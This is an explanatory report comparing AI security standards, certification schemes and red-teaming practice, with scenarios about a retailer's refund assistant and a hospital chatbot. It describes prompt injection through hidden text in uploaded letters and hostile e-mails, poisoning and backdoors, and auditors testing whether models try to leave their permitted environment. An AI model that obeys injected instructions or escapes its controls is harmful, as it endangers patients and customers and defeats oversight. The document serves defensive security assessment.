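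CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for the EU AI Act, prEN 18282, covers only AI-specific security, so a company that followed it alone could protect its model against poisoning but leave the server that runs the model without security updates.

Users of the draft first establish the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks. They then choose measures against five classes of threat:

- data poisoning
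- model poisoning
- adversarial attacks or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

Each class has measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the threat, for a total of 25 headings. Detection measures may look for odd data or behaviour. To "control" an attack means to limit its consequences over time, for example with a monthly cap on the retailer's refunds. NIST uses "control" for any security measure, so a buyer comparing the two sets of documents should watch for the difference.

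Threats related to generative AI have a separate heading without the five divisions. Judging by the page numbers, they get about a page, compared with about two for data poisoning. The shorter coverage may matter less than it seems, since the other five classes of threat can also affect a language model. Still, CEN-CENELEC defines direct and indirect prompt injection among its terms, and many deployers will look for those first.

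The draft prEN 18282 is more specific than ETSI's EN 304 223 about the kinds of test. The ETSI standard requires developers to test everything they release as part of a security assessment, but doesn't list the attacks to try. Clause 11 of the draft has separate headings for poisoning-resistance, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team testing, and for exploitation of the model or algorithm. It also covers which events in a system's life trigger tests and what the attacker is assumed to know. Nasr and colleagues found that these assumptions can change the result.

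Testing for resistance to poisoning is the hardest of these. A tester can deliberately poison a trial model and see what happens, or inspect the training data for suspicious documents, but neither method would show that a finished model has no backdoor.

CEN-CENELEC's draft allows for such difficulties. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft also doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. This is more realistic than simply requiring systems to withstand attacks, but it lets the provider make the first judgement about what is attainable, and a provider short of money may decide that few techniques are.

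The two European texts also use some terms differently. ETSI, like NIST, limits "data poisoning" to training data, while in the CEN-CENELEC draft the term clearly covers tampering with retrieved documents.

### What ISO/IEC 27090 and NIST's outline add

For each threat, ISO/IEC 27090 describes the attack, its consequences and ways to detect and reduce it. ISO27001security lists poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model theft, prompt injection and "output injection" among the threats. One clause covers how protective measures affect one another, which is useful because they can conflict. For example, a fraud detector that returns only broad risk levels is harder to attack, but its mistakes are also harder to spot. An annex shows which assets and stages of a system's life each attack affects.

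The standard emphasizes detection, but ISO27001security points out that passive controls also work against attacks nobody has detected. The payment service's check on refunds is one such control.

According to the same commentary, ISO/IEC 27090 largely disregards accidents, design faults and threats from a company's own staff. CEN-CENELEC also concentrates on "unauthorized third parties", a phrase that doesn't obviously include a disgruntled employee with permission to edit the training data. ETSI covers more, because it also requires systems to withstand unexpected inputs and failures (a "shall" provision). A company using ISO/IEC 27090 would need another document to cover threats from such an employee.

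NIST keeps the rules and adds explanations. Its outline assumes that an organisation already has the ordinary controls in place for a system of moderate importance. It then adapts a selection of controls to predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when machines will break down or sorts job applications. In all 11 examples in the summary table, NIST leaves the requirement unchanged and adds an explanation. In one, it also fills in a blank value that sets when to scan for vulnerabilities.

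| Existing control | What it means for predictive AI |
|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-06) | Applies to training software, services and AI agents as well as people |
| Baseline configuration (CM-02) | Includes the model's design, its software libraries and its data pipeline |
| Vulnerability scanning (RA-05) | Takes place at deployment, after significant changes to the model or data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk |
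| Prevention of data theft (SC-07(10)) | Covers information that attackers learn about the model or its training data by using the application |
| Real-time monitoring (SI-04(02)) | Looks for signs of poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information |

This suits an agency whose staff already know the catalogue. It also suggests that many of the new duties are less new than they look, at least for predictive models. But six of the 11 examples are not in the ordinary set of controls that NIST assumes is in place, so an agency would have to add some controls as well as reinterpret existing ones.

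NIST recommends checking inputs for system commands, much as companies check for SQL injection. This works well for a fraud detector, because a payment amount should be a number. But job applications contain free text, and if the software that sorts them uses a language model, an applicant can hide an instruction in ordinary English. The comparison with SQL injection doesn't help there, as David C of the NCSC warned.

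### A hospital that builds on another company's model

One scenario in ETSI's guide is a hospital whose chatbot gives general health advice and books appointments, using a language model rented from another company. Suppose patients can also upload letters from other doctors, which the chatbot summarises for hospital staff.

The model company is a developer, and the hospital is both a deployer and a developer. ETSI defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts a model or system, and the hospital wrote the assistant's instructions and connected it to the booking system. The hospital therefore can't assume that every rule for developers applies only to the model company. CEN-CENELEC's definition of a "provider" has a similar effect, because it includes an organisation that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. CEN-CENELEC intends prEN 18282 mainly for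 those who put high-risk systems on the market or into service.

The table divides the main duties under EN 304 223.

| Matter | What the model company owes | What the hospital owes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Shall test the model before release; should share the findings | Shall test the assistant before use; shall rerun evaluations on the model |
| Threats without a remedy | Shall tell the hospital | Shall tell the assistant's users |
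| Training data | Shall document public sources; should share the documentation | Shall do the same for public data it trains on |
| Patients' data | Shall explain to the hospital how it uses and stores the data | Shall explain this to patients |
| Access | Shall protect its interface against attack | Shall limit what the assistant can do in the booking system |
| Updates | Shall supply security updates where possible and announce them; should offer previews or fixed versions | Shall tell users before it updates the model |
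| Monitoring | Should monitor the model's performance and internal states | Shall log activity; should analyse the logs |
| Incidents | Shall have a tested plan; should help those affected | Shall have a tested plan; should help those affected |
| Retirement | Shall delete relevant data when it retires the model | Shall delete relevant data when it retires the assistant |

The model company owes the hospital these things only if it has agreed to follow the standard. The standard requires the hospital to investigate its suppliers and recommends that it ensure they follow the standard, but a large model company may refuse to negotiate. In one of the guide's examples, a company changes model suppliers because the old one refused to include limits on data logging and a ban on retraining in the contract. If only one supplier's model is good enough, the hospital has to accept that supplier's terms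 or do without the assistant.

Some problems remain even if both sides follow every "shall". For example, the hospital must warn users before it changes the model, but the model company has to announce only security updates. The company could change how the model summarises letters without telling anyone, and the hospital would then be unable to warn patients. A separate "shall" requires an outside developer to provide "all necessary information" to support the hospital's guidance for users, which arguably includes notice of changes. The hospital would do better to write a notice period into the contract. The guide suggests giving users a month's notice, so the hospital would need somewhat longer than that from the company to run its own tests first.

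Neither the hospital nor the model company can see a whole attack. All the patients' questions probably reach the company through the hospital's single account, so the company can't easily tell one person sending 1,000 hostile messages from 1,000 people asking about opening hours. The hospital can tell them apart, but has no access to the model's internal states. For a chatbot on a rented model, ETSI recommends "no action" on internal states, because another party operates the model. It also recommends no action to detect gradual changes in behaviour, reasoning that the model doesn't learn from users' prompts. This is a weak reason, because the supplier may replace the model at any time. Elsewhere the guide makes the better suggestion of tracking how often the chatbot has to pass a conversation to a person.

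To protect privacy, ETSI advises chatbot operators to log details such as times and session numbers, but not the full text unless it is anonymous or they need it for troubleshooting. After an attack, however, investigators need the exact words used to manipulate the assistant. If the hospital followed the advice strictly, it might know when the attack happened and in which session, but not how it worked. It could keep the full text in a restricted store for a week, but the text would be gone if the attack was discovered after that.

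A warning can do little about hidden instructions in uploaded letters. The model company tells the hospital about the risk and the hospital tells its patients, but a patient who receives a letter from a clinic has no practical way to check it for invisible text. The hospital could let the assistant summarise letters without access to the booking system or other patients' records, and have a member of staff compare each summary with the original. If the hospital relies on this check to reduce the risk, it must build and maintain technical measures to support the staff who carry it out (shall). ETSI recommends testing whether such reviewers decide correctly, which would show whether they still read the letters or approve the summaries without reading them.

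The hospital also needs to plan for the model supplier's failures. One of the guide's recovery plans for a chatbot is to switch to a second supplier, or to fixed messages if there isn't one. The second model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the hospital would have to evaluate it before an emergency (shall). A small hospital may be better off with the fixed messages and a telephone number.

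The ETSI standard may not clearly cover some patients. A patient who never uses the assistant isn't an "end-user", but she could still be harmed if a doctor relies on a wrong summary of her letter. She doesn't fit the definition of "affected entities" either, because it covers people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions, and she is directly affected. The wording looks like a drafting mistake for "indirectly affected", but even the corrected version might not include her. The standard recommends support after an incident for end-users and affected entities, so she could be left out. The hospital presumably has duties to her under other laws, but its incident plan should explicitly cover such patients.

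The hospital must delete its own conversation logs and settings when it switches the assistant off. The model company will probably keep the model running for other customers. Since the company hasn't retired the model, the rule on disposal doesn't clearly require it to delete the hospital's data. Data protection law may require this, but the hospital should still have a contract that sets a deletion date, covers backups and any fine-tuned copy of the model, and requires written confirmation.

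## What conformity with a standard shows about security

A developer that wants to sell the retailer a system may send a certificate. The certificate might be evidence that the developer follows a process, that the system has certain controls, or that the system resists certain attacks. The retailer cares most about resistance to attacks, but most certificates are weak evidence of it.

### Process, controls and resistance

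ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, is about process. An auditor checks whether the company assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and reviews its own decisions. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. According to iTeh Standards, a seller of standards, the rules cover how long an audit takes, who belongs on the audit team and when to suspend a certificate. These rules should make certificates from different auditors easier to compare, but the auditors do not have to attack the AI systems. A company could hold a certificate after deciding, in a properly recorded risk assessment, to let its AI assistant issue unchecked refunds.

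EN 304 223, ETSI's European Standard for AI security, has requirements of all three kinds. The table shows how an assessor might check five of them.

| Requirement | Possible check | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Train staff in AI security | Read the training records | The company follows a process |
| Test the system before release | Ask for the test report | The company follows a process |
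| Publish hashes of model components | Calculate a hash and compare it | The system has a control |
| Protect a public interface | Send too many queries and see whether the limit works | The system has a control |
| Design the system to withstand attacks | Attack it | The system resisted those attacks |

The requirement to withstand attacks is the only one here that an assessor can't settle by reading a record or trying out one function. But because it concerns how the company designs and builds the system, an assessor might accept design documents as evidence and never send a hostile e-mail. A buyer should ask whether the assessor tested the system with attacks or only read the documents.

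### How an assessor checks conformity with EN 304 223

According to ETSI, its companion document for assessors, TS 104 216, gives guidance on evaluating AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223. Wired-Gov described the document as still in development in January 2026, so a buyer should ask which version an assessor used, if any. Companies can claim to meet EN 304 223 without using it, because the standard lists it among documents that "are not required for conformance".

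A shared method would be useful because the wording allows different interpretations. Developers must ensure they have tested everything they release "as part of a security assessment process". One assessor might accept a report on 20 well-known jailbreaks, while another might expect attacks written for this particular system. Both readings are defensible, and the two certificates would look the same.

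Certificates also go out of date. When ETSI (2026) announced a separate specification, TS 104 008, it argued that one-off audits are no longer enough for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. The specification sets out a method for automated, continuous assessment. This should work well for things that software can check, such as whether the query limit is still on or whether somebody has changed the system prompt. It would work less well for testing resistance to attacks if the software only repeated the same attacks every night.

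### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own systems' compliance. For example, the provider of a program that sifts job applications can check its own quality management and technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark without having an outsider test the program.

An outside assessor, called a notified body, examines some other systems. Medical devices and other products that already needed such an examination generally still do. A provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess them itself if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. Following a standard can therefore reduce the outside scrutiny a system gets.

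The presumption of conformity is a legal advantage, not a finding about security. It applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority can challenge it only by choosing the system for inspection, and most buyers will never learn whether that happened.

Self-assessment has some value. A provider that signs a false declaration risks a fine, and its own staff know the system better than any outside assessor. It is also much cheaper, which matters to a small company. But the person who signs usually wants to start selling the product, and the file won't include weaknesses that nobody looked for.

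### Independent testers and acceptance criteria

EN 304 223 requires testing but only recommends "independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". A developer can therefore meet every requirement even if the team that built the model also tests it.

A separate team in the same company has some independence, and an outside firm has more, although it may hope for another contract. Independent testers also need the power to affect a release. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* points out that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team might recommend it but often can't enforce it. The retailer should therefore ask who received the testers' report and whether that person could have delayed the release.

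What counts as a pass is even less clear. EN 304 223 has no pass mark. The draft standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026)), has a clause on acceptance criteria, and the draft's scope refers to "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the clause shares one page with four other headings, so it can hardly contain a separate pass mark for every kind of attack and system. Providers will probably have to set many of the criteria themselves.

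The draft lets a provider substitute another measure for a technique it can't achieve. Whether the provider then passes depends on how well it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Authorities can ask for this documentation, but a customer normally can't unless the contract allows it. A hospital buying a high-risk system should ask for a list of the substituted measures and the reasons for them.

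### Whether a numerical pass mark is possible

A standard that required an attack success rate below 1% would mean little unless it also specified the attacks, the number of attempts, the version of the system and the harm that counts as a success. CAISI's testers got very different results from old and new attacks on the same model. If a standard published a fixed set of attacks, developers would train their models on it. A secret set that an independent body renewed every few months would be harder to train for, but results from different years would no longer be comparable.

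Chance can also distort the result, even if the attempts are independent. Suppose testers send 300 hostile e-mails and fail the assistant if any of them succeeds. An assistant with a true attack success rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would fail about 78% of the time. A fair test is possible but needs ten times as many e-mails. With 3,000 e-mails and a limit of 20 successes, the same assistant would pass about 92% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1% would pass only about 3% of the time.

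A developer can also improve its chances by repeating the test in private. An assistant with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-e-mail test, so a developer that runs the test 14 times has about an even chance of passing at least once. A certificate based on the best result would be misleading, so the scheme should require testers to report every attempt.

Pass marks work better for controls in ordinary software. If testers send the payment service 1,000 refund requests with invented order numbers, it should reject all of them, and a single payment is a clear failure. For some image classifiers, researchers can even prove that no change below a given size will alter the label of a particular picture. (The proof would not cover the man in the wig, whose disguise was a much larger change.)

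A numerical score for a system built on a language model is most useful as a minimum requirement. Failing to resist many well-known attacks is a serious problem, and a buyer can reasonably reject an assistant for it, but resisting them all is not enough to show that the assistant is secure.

The retailer could also set a limit on losses rather than on the success rate of attacks. It might require that no attack in the test extract more than 500 euros in a month, whatever text the attacker gets the model to produce. The payment service can enforce that limit, and testers can check it without guessing which prompts thieves will invent.

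### The security-theatre objection

Some critics call AI red teaming security theatre, meaning that it makes people feel safer without making them much safer. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports their worry that the practice is "more performative than substantive" and helps to hide the reckless release of harmful technology. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) connects this with how companies deal with governments. By acknowledging a danger and pointing to the red teaming it already does, a company encourages regulators to see its work as responsible and perhaps to include the same practice in their rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times.

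The best-known evidence for the objection comes from the six early exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Only half of the developers or organisers published specific examples of what they found. The reports often gave few details of the fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the developers had dealt with the risks. In one exercise, evaluators with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A team that does this can report many successful attacks while leaving most of the system untested.

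The release of all six models is weak evidence that the red teaming was theatre. Owners rarely abandon a website after a penetration test, and nobody calls the test theatre if they repair the flaws. The lack of detail about repairs to the models is more troubling, but the six cases are old and all were described publicly, so developers may have done more in private. In every case, red teaming also revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is hard to reconcile with its being only theatre.

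In conventional security, the practical answer to the objection is to make every test part of a cycle of repair. Majumdar and colleagues agree that red teaming without such a cycle is "merely a performative exercise". They would borrow methods from the security field, including continuous monitoring and incident response. On this view, a company can tell a real test from a performance by what changed afterwards.

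Majumdar and colleagues concede that these methods may not transfer fully to AI, because AI systems behave probabilistically and depend heavily on their social setting. The reply therefore works well for a system's ordinary controls, which testers can reliably retest, but only partly for the model.

Deciding on the consequences before the test would help with both. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes questions for this purpose, including what level of risk is acceptable, how the organisers will judge success, who will make the repairs and who will hold that person to account. The retailer could commit in writing to switching off the refund tool if any attack gets past the payment service. If its managers won't make any such commitment before the test, they probably care more about having the report than about its findings.

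### Whether certified organisations suffer fewer breaches

If certification is evidence of security, certified organisations should suffer fewer successful attacks than similar uncertified ones. Some evidence from conventional cybersecurity is encouraging. The British government says that organisations certified under Cyber Essentials, its scheme for five basic controls such as firewalls and prompt updates, are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance.

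The certificate may not have caused all of this large difference. Organisations that volunteer for certification may already be more careful or do less risky work. Small British firms can also get insurance automatically with the certificate, and some may hardly remember they have it, which would reduce their claims without preventing attacks. The comparison could also understate the certificate's effect, because companies with better logs discover breaches that careless ones miss.

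A company that was recently certified as meeting a security standard can still have a disastrous breach. The American retailer Target passed an assessment against the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013. By mid-December, thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million cards. The standard may still have prevented other attacks, so this one case does not show that it was useless.

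Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the same companies before and after certification, or by offering free certification to a random selection of applicants. Either study would need many companies. If 5% of uncertified AI assistants had a serious incident each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 assistants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, and companies would have to report incidents honestly.

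None of this evidence applies easily to AI. Cyber Essentials can protect the server that runs the retailer's assistant, but its five controls do not stop the model from following instructions in a hostile e-mail that arrives through the normal channel.

### AIUC-1 certification and insurance

AIUC-1, the certification scheme for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), combines an audit with attacks on the system. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC runs the technical tests and repeats them every quarter between annual audits. Outside auditors collect evidence and write the reports. One auditor, BSI, says it audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

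An AIUC-1 certificate can therefore be evidence of a process, a set of controls and resistance to certain attacks. According to Schellman, another auditor, the tests examine how the system performs in production against threats such as prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls. This evidence is more relevant to the retailer than a certificate for good management.

The main weakness is that AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps clients fix the gaps it finds before testing clients. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. The client also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit.

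AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent failed, which gives them an incentive to be strict that an ordinary auditor lacks. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear itself, compared with its fees. It also applies only to losses that the policy covers, and a customer whose address leaks may suffer harm that never becomes an insurance claim.

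Kvist, one of the founders, told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass the audit could get better insurance terms, as drivers do for airbags and anti-lock brakes. Car insurers can calculate such discounts from decades of accident records, but insurers of AI agents have very few records, so for now a discount would reflect a judgement about the controls more than proof that they reduce losses. The evidence should improve as claims accumulate, and insurers may eventually know more about the value of AI certificates than anyone else.

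Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. For example, a certificate for the retailer's read-only assistant would be little evidence of how secure the version that can issue refunds is. He also suggests asking for the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He suggests looking closely at the evidence on safety and society too, because a company can meet some of those requirements with documents alone.

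### The outside auditors of six American companies

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The companies had already signed an accord with the administration in September, which contained commitments but no dates for them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the new deadlines:

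| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

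The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. That would show it had begun a process, but not that its models had any particular control or could resist any attack.

The planned controls are more specific. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, they are meant to monitor models so that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could test this by giving a model a tempting opportunity to leave its permitted environment and checking whether the controls detect it. This would be much harder than reading the company's monitoring policy, but it would give much better evidence of whether the controls work.

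If each company writes its own minimum standards, the six audits may not be comparable, and a company with modest standards could pass more easily than one with ambitious ones. The standards are due a month after the auditors are, so the auditors will at first have no agreed minimum to measure against. They could use that month to object to standards so vague that any company would pass.
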